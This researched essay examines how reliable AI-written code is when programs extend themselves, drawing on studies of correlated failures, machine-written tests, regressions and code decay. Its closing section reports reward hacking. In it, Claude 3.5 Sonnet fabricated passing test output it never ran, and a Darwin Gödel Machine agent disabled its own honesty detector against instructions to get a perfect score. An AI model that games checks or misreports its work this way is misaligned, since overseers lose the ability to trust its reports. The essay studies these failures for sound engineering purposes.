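The same reasoning applies to a vote among candidate programs, like the one in Cai and colleagues' prototype. If each of five candidates has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a majority is wrong 20% of the time, so voting doesn't help. A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose every candidate fails on the same 10% of requests, and each also makes enough independent mistakes to be wrong 20% of the time overall. A majority is then wrong for about 11% of requests. With 25 candidates, a majority would be wrong only 0.04% of the time if all mistakes were independent, but still about 10% of the time in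 the mixed case.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

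Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. More than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and these students forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not think the specification was to blame.

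Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it. They had originally concluded only that voting might still help, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents and found the same result (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in a rule about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given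 size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that two members share.

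### Tests written after the code

A model that reads the code before writing the tests has another way to repeat its mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem in three sets of Python tasks. For each problem, the researchers chose the faulty program whose fault was hardest to expose, among those that ran and passed at least half of the reference tests. The model then wrote tests, and a fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

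Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, found about 25% of the faults. When the same models wrote tests in the conversation where they had just produced the faulty code, those tests found about 14%. The table shows the average loss for each way of showing the model the code.

| What the model worked from | Faults found, compared with the description alone |
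|---|---|
| The conversation in which it wrote the code | 11.7 points lower |
| Description and code | 13.2 points lower |
| Code only | 15.1 points lower |
| Code, which it summarized first | 15.5 points lower |
| Code, with step-by-step reasoning | 13.4 points lower |
| Code, with questions to check its own tests | 13.4 points lower |

Giving the models the description as well as the code improved the result by only 1.9 points, which suggests that they mostly treated the code as the specification. More tests did not help either. The 4,374 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the description alone found more faults than the 7,789 it wrote when it also checked its own work, though both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code.

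Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions in one set of problems vaguer in three ways. Tests based on the vaguer descriptions alone still found 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests based on the original descriptions and the code together.

The 25% does not mean that machine-written tests miss three-quarters of all faults, because the researchers had removed the easy ones and did not test the most capable current models. The comparison between the two workflows is more informative than either figure, since all five models did worse after seeing the code.

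### Reaching a fault without noticing it

A test can pass even when the code it runs gives a wrong result. Researchers say that such a test triggers the fault without detecting it. For example, the bill-splitter loses a cent when it divides 100.00 among three people, but a test that expects three shares of 33.33 still passes.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens. The same five models wrote 233,300 programs for four sets of Python problems, half of them from descriptions with deliberate defects such as missing details. Of these, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded 43,272 as too easy to expose and kept the hardest remaining fault for each model and problem, which left 6,066. They then drew test suites from a large pool of machine-written tests. On average, the suites triggered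 32–39% of the faults but detected only about 1–2%.

Hamidi and colleagues next tried to correct the tests. They took inputs known to trigger a fault, hid the faulty code, and asked a model to write the expected output from the description. This raised the detection rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points in suites chosen by one of their three methods. The best result was 28.6%, up from 1%, for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. Even with these inputs and without the misleading code, no corrected suite found more than about 30% of the faults.

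Puzzlingly, the detection rate did not change in any of 40 comparisons using suites chosen by the other two methods. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to replacing only the expected outputs, not the inputs, but they did the same in the suites that improved. The 30% figure is therefore less certain than the main finding, that the tests reached many more faults than they detected.

Models do better on some real bugs. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 bugs from open-source Java projects, each with a test that exposes it. They removed the check at the end of each test and asked a model to write a new one. When the model could read the whole faulty class (a unit of related code), its check distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one in 54% of cases, compared with about 40% when it had less of the code. The models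 were GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, both old by now.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that models should not see the code. A contest problem comes with a full description, so the code adds little except its mistakes. In Bodicoat and colleagues' experiment, the model had no description of what the code should do, but the surrounding class supplied names, comments and related functions that hint at it. The new check also had to compile, which it did 76% of the time when the model saw the whole class and 49% of the time when it saw only the test.

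Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried the opposite arrangement on ten real bugs from one Java library. They gave five models only a plain-language requirement and had them write code to judge whether an output was right. The verdicts from the best model's code, DeepSeek-V3's, matched the researchers' interpretation of the requirement in 89% of cases and the software's actual behaviour in 86%. The sample is tiny, and Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after reading how developers had fixed the bug, a degree of hindsight that few users of a self-extending program will have when they describe what they want.

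### Tests that protect a fault

If a test with the wrong expected output passes on faulty code, it joins the suite, and the program reruns it after every change. When someone fixes the fault, the test fails and makes the fix look like a regression. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test. A fault-revealing test fails until someone fixes the code.

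Their October study used 145 pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made 60,780 small changes to the code around these pull requests, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They kept a change only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write, within eight attempts, a test that caught it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version, and it wrote a test for the changed lines.

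| Project | Fault-revealing | Fault-enforcing | Passes on both versions | Fails on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, but even without those, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones.

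Part of the imbalance comes from how such tools accept tests. The model could revise its test up to six times, until the test passed on the code it was given and ran the changed lines. When that code is faulty, a passing test cannot reveal the fault. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed when the attempts ran out, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. If we count only the tests such a tool would keep, the fault-enforcing share rises to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas, and the fault-revealing share falls to zero.

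When the tools discard failing tests, they lose the only ones that reveal faults, but keeping all the failing tests would produce many false alarms. Only 11–14% of them revealed the planted fault, and the rest also failed on the correct code. Someone would have to investigate about eight failures to find one real fault, and on code with no fault every failure would be a false alarm.

The figures in the table apply only to faulty code. If one change in ten in an ordinary project contained a fault of this kind, between 0.8% and 1.7% of all the generated tests would be fault-enforcing. Mechanical faults like a swapped sign also differ from those caused by misunderstanding a request, and Charoosaei and colleagues noticed that many of the faults their tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. The set was limited to faults that a model could catch, which made it easier still. This suggests that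 machine-written tests would reveal an even smaller share of realistic faults.

Fault-enforcing tests hardly ever start catching the fault as the code changes. The researchers followed 2,480 of them through later pull requests, reinserting the fault each time, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. At the end, 83–91% still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The generated tests ended up catching the fault in only seven cases, and only because later code happened to crash on it.

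These figures show how long the tests would last if nobody removed the fault, not how long a fault would go unnoticed. Tests by the projects' developers later caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A self-extending program may have no such tests. If its generator wrote both the bill-splitter and the test that expects 33.33 three times, an agent that later repairs the bill-splitter will see that test fail and may put the mistake back.

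### What functional tests do not ask

All these studies test whether a function returns the right answer. A function that does can still be insecure, because attackers enter inputs that ordinary users would not.

Suppose an agent adds a search box to the expense recorder. The search function puts whatever the user types into a database command and runs it. The function finds "dinner" and "taxi", returns an empty list for "yacht", and passes every test. But a visitor could make it delete every record by typing a fragment of database code. Programmers call this an injection attack. Random inputs are very unlikely to expose this flaw, because the fragment has to be valid code in exactly the right place.

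A less obvious example from Bodicoat and colleagues' set of real bugs was in jsoup, a Java library that programs use to clean up web pages. It affected the list of page elements considered safe. When a programmer copied this list, the copy shared some of its contents with the original, so permitting a new element in one list also permitted it in the other. A test that only made a copy and compared the two lists would have passed. The test that exposed the bug made a copy, changed the original and then checked that the copy had stayed the same.

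Security testing partly reverses the oracle problem. The expected result is often easy to state (a search must never delete a record, whatever the user types), but an input that breaks the rule is hard to find. Models are better suited to looking for such inputs than to working out thousands of correct outputs, provided that somebody tells them to attack the function as well as confirm that it works. Human reviewers need the same prompting. In the code-review experiment described earlier, developers often noticed a vulnerability only once they knew there was one.

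Tests of a function's output also miss side effects, such as a weather function sending the user's location to an advertiser. The sandbox has to handle those.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Writing the tests before the code has the best support. The comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues isolates the effect of seeing the code, and SelfEvolve did better in its own trial when it generated the tests first. SelfEvolve also writes a second set of tests after reading the finished function. These are useful for finding awkward inputs, but their expected outputs are likely to copy the function's mistakes. It would be better for one component to read the code and choose the inputs, and for another to work out the expected outputs from the request alone.

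The same model's misunderstanding can still end up in both the code and the tests. Having a different model write the tests might help, but the evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of program versions that had each failed at least once. Of the pairs from the same coding tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) of the pairs from different tools, which mostly ran different companies' models. A second model is worth having if it costs little, but its agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The experiment measured mistakes in programs, and mistakes in tests might overlap more or less.

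Mutation testing checks a program's tests by making many small changes to the program, running the tests on each altered copy and counting how many copies fail at least one test. If changing a plus to a minus in the bill-splitter makes no test fail, the tests don't adequately check that calculation. Software engineers have long regarded mutation testing as stricter than coverage, which only records which lines or branches the tests ran.

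For machine-written code, the advantage of test suites chosen to catch planted faults almost disappears. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, these suites triggered 32.2% of the real faults, compared with 32.9% for suites chosen to run every line and 38.9% for suites chosen to take every branch. The planted faults seem unlike the mistakes that models make.

Mutation testing also compares each altered copy with the current code, which may be wrong. The test that expects 33.33 three times would score well, because it fails whenever a change alters the shares. If a change fixed the bug by restoring the lost cent, the test would fail on the corrected copy, and the tool would count that as a success. Planted faults are more useful for assessing a validator. A developer can plant them in a function known to be correct, as Charoosaei and colleagues did, and count how many the validator catches.

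Hiding the tests from the agent that writes the code stops it from fitting the code to them, but does not make the tests correct or thorough. The experiment by Ron and colleagues gives an idea of how well hidden tests work under good conditions. The agents saw 15 worked examples but not the 200 tests, and a reference program supplied the right answers. Of the 52 programs that ran without crashing, 25 turned out to be faulty. The hidden tests caught four of these, and the other 21 failed only in the later run of a million inputs.

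Most of those faults affected few inputs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 7,000. A reference program can produce the correct answers for those tests with almost no effort, but without one, somebody has to supply all 7,000 answers, or at least a property that every answer must satisfy.

A new function in a self-extending program usually has no reference program to compare it with, and nobody has prepared hidden tests for a request that has just arrived. The program has to rely instead on examples the user has corrected and on properties such as the bill-splitter's sum rule, which it can check on any number of random bills.

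## Does software stay reliable as changes accumulate?

A change can pass all its own tests and still break something elsewhere in the program. Suppose each change has a 98% chance of leaving everything else working, independently of the others. After 50 changes, the chance that nothing has broken is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to be 95%, each change would need about a 99.9% chance of leaving everything else working.

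This assumes that nobody repairs the damage. Suppose instead that whenever something is broken, each new change has a probability r of fixing everything. In the long run, the program then works fully for a fraction r / (r + 0.02) of the time, which is 96% if r is one half but 50% if r is only 2%. Reliability therefore depends on how often agents repair damage as well as how often they cause it.

### Broken behaviour and technical debt

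A program can also get worse while everything in it still works. Meir Lehman observed in his laws of software evolution, published in 1980, that a program grows more complex as people keep changing it, which makes it harder to change again. Programmers can counter this by refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does, but that takes time and adds no features. The difficulty of changing code matters because maintenance makes up 60–80% of software's lifetime cost, according to a classic estimate cited in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

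Technical debt is the extra work that a quick solution creates later. Suppose a user asks the agent to make the expense recorder handle pounds as well as yuan, and the agent copies the recorder and changes the currency sign. Both versions pass their tests. But when the user later asks for a field that records who paid, an agent has to find and change both.

Rerunning old tests can reveal broken behaviour but not duplicated code, so it matters which of these problems does more harm when agents build on their own work.

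### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of building on an agent's own code in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and turned each change into a task with a short instruction and hidden tests. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference in success measures that effect.

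Pan and colleagues call this benchmark SWE-Maintain. Before accepting a sequence, they replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code caused the failure.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because on the first task, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

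When Pan and colleagues also required every earlier test to pass, the gap widened to 14.0 points. The table divides the pairs by the state of the agent's own code before the new task.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
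| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the agents' own codebases already failed an earlier test. Only 1.9% of runs that started from these codebases passed all the old and new tests. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because an old failure counts against the run unless the agent fixes a fault it wasn't told about. But agents also scored 7.6 points lower on the new task.

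Software can become less reliable as changes accumulate because an agent may reuse its own faulty code. In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from a piece of text. It split the text in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. When its next task was to accept text elsewhere in the program, it reused the faulty method. When the same agent started that task from the developers' code instead, it used their correct method and passed.

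Where the agent's code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues removed ten pairs in which the earlier changes had already completed the new task and 18 that they could not check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents scored 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to build on.

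Many of those failing tests were for features that had never worked. The tests for the first task check what the agent was asked to add, so the second task starts with a failure whenever the agent got the first one wrong, which happened about 57% of the time on average. The experiment left the faulty change in place and moved on, whereas a self-extending program with a sound validator would reject the change or try again.

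The runs that started from the developers' code better show how often agents break working features, because all earlier tests passed at the start. Agents solved the new task in about 46% of these runs, but they did so without failing an earlier test in only 34%. Roughly a quarter of the successful changes therefore broke something, far more than the 2% in the opening example. However, the conditions were harsh, because agents could not see the earlier tests and 61% of the tasks involved a file that an earlier change in the same sequence had also altered.

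### How far the reassuring result goes

A pair was included in the 619 only if the agent had already done well, so the pairs are not a random sample. Their tasks were also easier. When agents started from the developers' code, they passed all the tests in 54.3% of these pairs, compared with 23.7% of the pairs where the agent's own code had failed an earlier test. Comparing results on the same task removes this difference in difficulty, but it cannot show what would happen on harder tasks, where code might pass its tests and still be badly organized.

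Three changes are also too few for much technical debt to build up. The median project had 1,744 lines of code, and the developers' median change was 17 lines. Pan and colleagues looked for signs of debt in the agents' code, such as its size and complexity, but none predicted when the code would hinder the next task. They had only 36 cases in which an agent succeeded when starting from the developers' code but failed when starting from its own, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

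They also describe a case where an agent's change caused failures only later. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The project later gained code that relied on the developers' definitions, and eight of ten tests then failed in the agent's version. A longer experiment would probably find more such cases.

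### Longer sequences and larger changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences of changes. It grouped the commits (saved changes) of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each adding a coherent piece of functionality. Each project has 9 to 23 milestones, and the developers' own version of a milestone averages 570 lines. Agents worked through the milestones in order, building on their own earlier code.

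The main result is a score that combines two measures:

recall = tests the agent fixed / tests it had to fix

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. Suppose an agent fixes 8 of the 10 required tests but breaks 12 others. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 9/21, or 0.43, and its score is 0.56.

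The leading models scored above 80% when agents started each milestone from the developers' code. When agents built on their own code, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. These scores are not pass rates, though other researchers sometimes describe the drop as a fall in pass rates. Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share of milestones with every test passing, at 13.4%. The drop in score was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

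Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate throughout the sequence, but precision stopped improving early because the agents broke old features faster than they repaired them. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests. Agents that tested moderately did best, and constant testing did not help.

The drop is much larger than the 5.6 points in SWE-Maintain, probably because the sequences are longer, the changes are more than 30 times as large as SWE-Maintain's median, and one mistake can affect many later milestones. The models are also older, so current ones would probably score higher.

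SWE-CI imitates continuous integration, the practice of making small changes often and running the tests after each one. Chen and colleagues chose 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with the two versions in each pair separated by an average of 233 days and 71 commits. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The agents repeat this for up to 20 rounds to try to pass all the later version's tests.

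Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. If a model used all 20 rounds, a 25% chance of avoiding regressions throughout would correspond to about 93% per round, and a 50% chance to about 97%. Even the best models therefore probably had a lower chance of avoiding regressions in each round than the 98% in the opening example. However, the agent that wrote the code was not allowed to run tests, which is a severe handicap. Chen and colleagues also found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

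Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks that the agents solved. Most models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the developers did, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers used the extra lines to organize the code for later changes. However, the index measures maintainability only indirectly, and researchers disagree about how well such an index predicts the effort of future work.

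### How agents' code decays

SWE-Maintain, SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI all start from a program that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents start from nothing, as Cai and colleagues' prototype did. Its 36 problems have three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in all. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections, so an agent that writes the first version only for Python will have a lot to rewrite.

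Orlanski and colleagues measure decay in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so each "if" raises it. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has three functions of 16 lines and complexity 4, and one of 81 lines and complexity 16. The small functions weigh 16 each and the large one weighs 144, so erosion is 144/192, or 0.75.

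Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command options with its own loop, which handled seven options with seven nearly identical pieces of code.

Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Those projects also decayed more slowly, but the rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint and a commit are different amounts of work. The difference in verbosity may be somewhat inflated, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote the list of wasteful patterns with agents' habits in mind.

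None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Newer models have hardly improved on this. The highest score in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is GPT-6 Astra's 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints compared with GPT-5.5's 29. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reached 14.3% and 13.3%. The measure is very strict, since a model that makes a mistake at the first checkpoint and never fixes it also fails every later checkpoint. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour the specification explicitly mentions, Opus 5.5 passed 74% of checkpoints.

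The newer code is tidier in some respects. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's code had a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the average for the GitHub projects. Its erosion was still well above that of the GitHub projects, at 0.56 on the highest setting and 0.70 on medium.

Telling models to write tidier code did not make them pass all tests more often. Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid a list of wasteful habits. This cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed all tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The other two models did no better than before. This is evidence against untidy code being the main reason for failure at later checkpoints. Tidiness may still have helped, because the extra instructions may have distracted the models from the task, but over three to eight steps any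 benefit was too small to offset such a distraction.

With tidier instructions, the programs started in better condition, but in most cases they still got worse at about the same rate.

### What happened in projects that adopted agents

Benchmarks cover a few hours of an agent's work on a program, while real projects continue for years. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

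In their first month using Cursor, projects added three to five times as much code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Much of both increases came from the programs getting larger. After He and colleagues adjusted for program size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%.

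He and colleagues also estimated that doubling complexity cuts the amount of code added the next month by 64.5%, but this figure seems to come from a mistake in converting from logarithms. Their coefficient of −0.718 implies a cut of about 39%, since 2^−0.718 is 0.61. For the observed 42% rise in complexity, it implies a cut of about 22%. That reduction matters, but it is too small to cancel the initial gain. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to do that. They think many developers simply got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

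A later study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), followed 518 projects to examine agents that write whole pull requests. Most of the projects adopted these agents between April and July 2025. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. Projects that already used an AI code editor showed no clear gain in speed. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. In the second group, however, it was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived, so they may not have caused all of the increase.

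Giving agents written instructions may limit the rise in complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these projects according to whether they kept files of coding rules or other settings for AI tools alongside the code. Among projects without an earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them, while both groups gained speed. The files may not be the reason for the difference, because teams that write down their rules are probably more careful in other ways too.

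Complexity is only a sign of future trouble, so some researchers instead look at how long code lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites Xia and Miller's study of 182 projects, in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrections.

How long code lasts before someone modifies it varies between agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares lines written by agents and people in the same projects. Developers were about a third less likely to modify a line by GitHub's Copilot than a line of the same age by a person. For OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the differences could be due to chance. Lines in new files and test files also tend to last longer, and agents that people supervise write more of both.

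How long code survives would be an even worse measure for a self-extending program. If nobody reads the code, a faulty function can go unchanged for as long as a good one.

### Which cost matters more

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that broken behaviour is the main problem, while He and colleagues' suggest that complexity has a lasting effect in slowing development. These findings are compatible because they concern different workers and periods. Pan and colleagues measured whether an agent could complete its next task after one or two earlier changes. He and colleagues measured how much code a team added over several months, and most of the people involved had to read the existing code. Untidy code may hinder agents less than it hinders people. When agents in SWE-Maintain succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when working on their own code, a difference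 that could be due to chance.

For the next few changes, the evidence favours protecting behaviour that already works. This evidence is strongest for small changes, and it fits the SWE-Milestone result that agents keep adding features while breaking old ones. Nobody has run Pan and colleagues' paired comparison over dozens of changes, long enough for untidy code to matter. The results also do not support McCarthy's claim that agents now compound correctness, at least when the agents cannot run the earlier tests.

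A self-extending program can run those tests. It should keep the tests for every function it accepts, rerun them all after each change and undo any change that makes one fail, unless the user has asked for the old behaviour to change. Neither Cai and colleagues' prototype nor SelfEvolve does this, although EvoX Genesis did when it built its compiler. Rerunning the tests takes little time. Fifty functions with five tests each, at one second per test, take about four minutes, or less if the program runs many of the tests at the same time.

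How much this helps depends on what share of breakages the tests catch. In the opening example, each change has a 2% chance of breaking something, so the chance that 50 changes break nothing is 36%. If the old tests catch 80% of breakages, 0.4% of changes still do unnoticed damage, and the chance that 50 changes do none rises to 82%. If the tests catch only a quarter of breakages, that chance is 47%.

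Tests that protect old behaviour are easier to write than tests for new code, because the program can record what the expense recorder does now and check that it does the same after later changes. It doesn't need to establish whether the current output is right. But such tests also preserve existing mistakes, and the study of fault-enforcing tests found that they can do so for months. When an old test fails, the program should compare the test with the user's original request before deciding whether the test or the new code is wrong.

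Some failures appear only when functions run together. The expense recorder and the currency converter share a file, so the program needs a test that records a dinner, converts the amount and then checks the monthly total. A program that only adds functions still needs this test, though it can skip many others.

Untidy code is less urgent to fix. The validator could reject very complex functions, and an agent could occasionally merge duplicates, then rerun the old tests in case the merge broke something. This may not be worth the trouble for a program with a dozen functions, but it becomes more worthwhile once there are hundreds, or if a person may someday have to repair the program. The program could also offer to delete functions that the user has not opened for a year, which would leave less code to maintain and less for the next change to break.

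## Do agents keep to the task and leave the checks alone?

Rerunning old tests protects a program only if its agents leave those tests alone. The Genesis agents gave reasons for the tests they removed from their list, but an agent without good reasons could also raise its pass rate by removing tests.

Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing the work that the check should confirm. A good set of tests catches a fair share of ordinary mistakes, because those mistakes arise independently of the tests. But tests that catch 80% of ordinary mistakes in a bill-splitter may catch none of the programs an agent wrote just to pass them. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for desired results, and a shortcut can earn the same reward as honest work (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,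 ніж конкуренти*, 2026). An agent that edits its own code may also be able to edit the check.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known program whose agents rewrite themselves is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It rewrites an agent and then measures how well the new agent does on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would first prove that the rewrite will help.

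The search begins with an archive of one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, and the parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent then tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140.

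The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Scores matter when the system chooses the next parent. Each agent gets a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a selection weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no working children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives unusual designs a chance to lead to better agents. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

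After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so all the gain came from changes to the scaffold. These included replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best.

Some of the gains carried over to a benchmark the search had not used, so the agents had not merely fitted the test tasks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the search did worse when the original agent made every edit, and when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

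One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, which is too expensive for adding something like a weather function. The agents worked in a sandbox and could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the system had a small fixed core.

### An agent that defeated an honesty check

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to reduce a form of dishonesty. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes claimed to have run tests that all passed, and invented their output, when it had run nothing. The researchers built a detector for these false reports and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

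Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by altering its own code so that the detector no longer worked. It did this without solving the problem and despite an instruction to leave the relevant part alone. Zhang and colleagues found this by inspecting the agent's changes. Choosing between the agents by score alone would have favored the second.

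A long search makes this kind of result likely even if cheating is rare. If each edit had a 1% chance of fooling the detector, 150 edits would have a 78% chance of including at least one that did.

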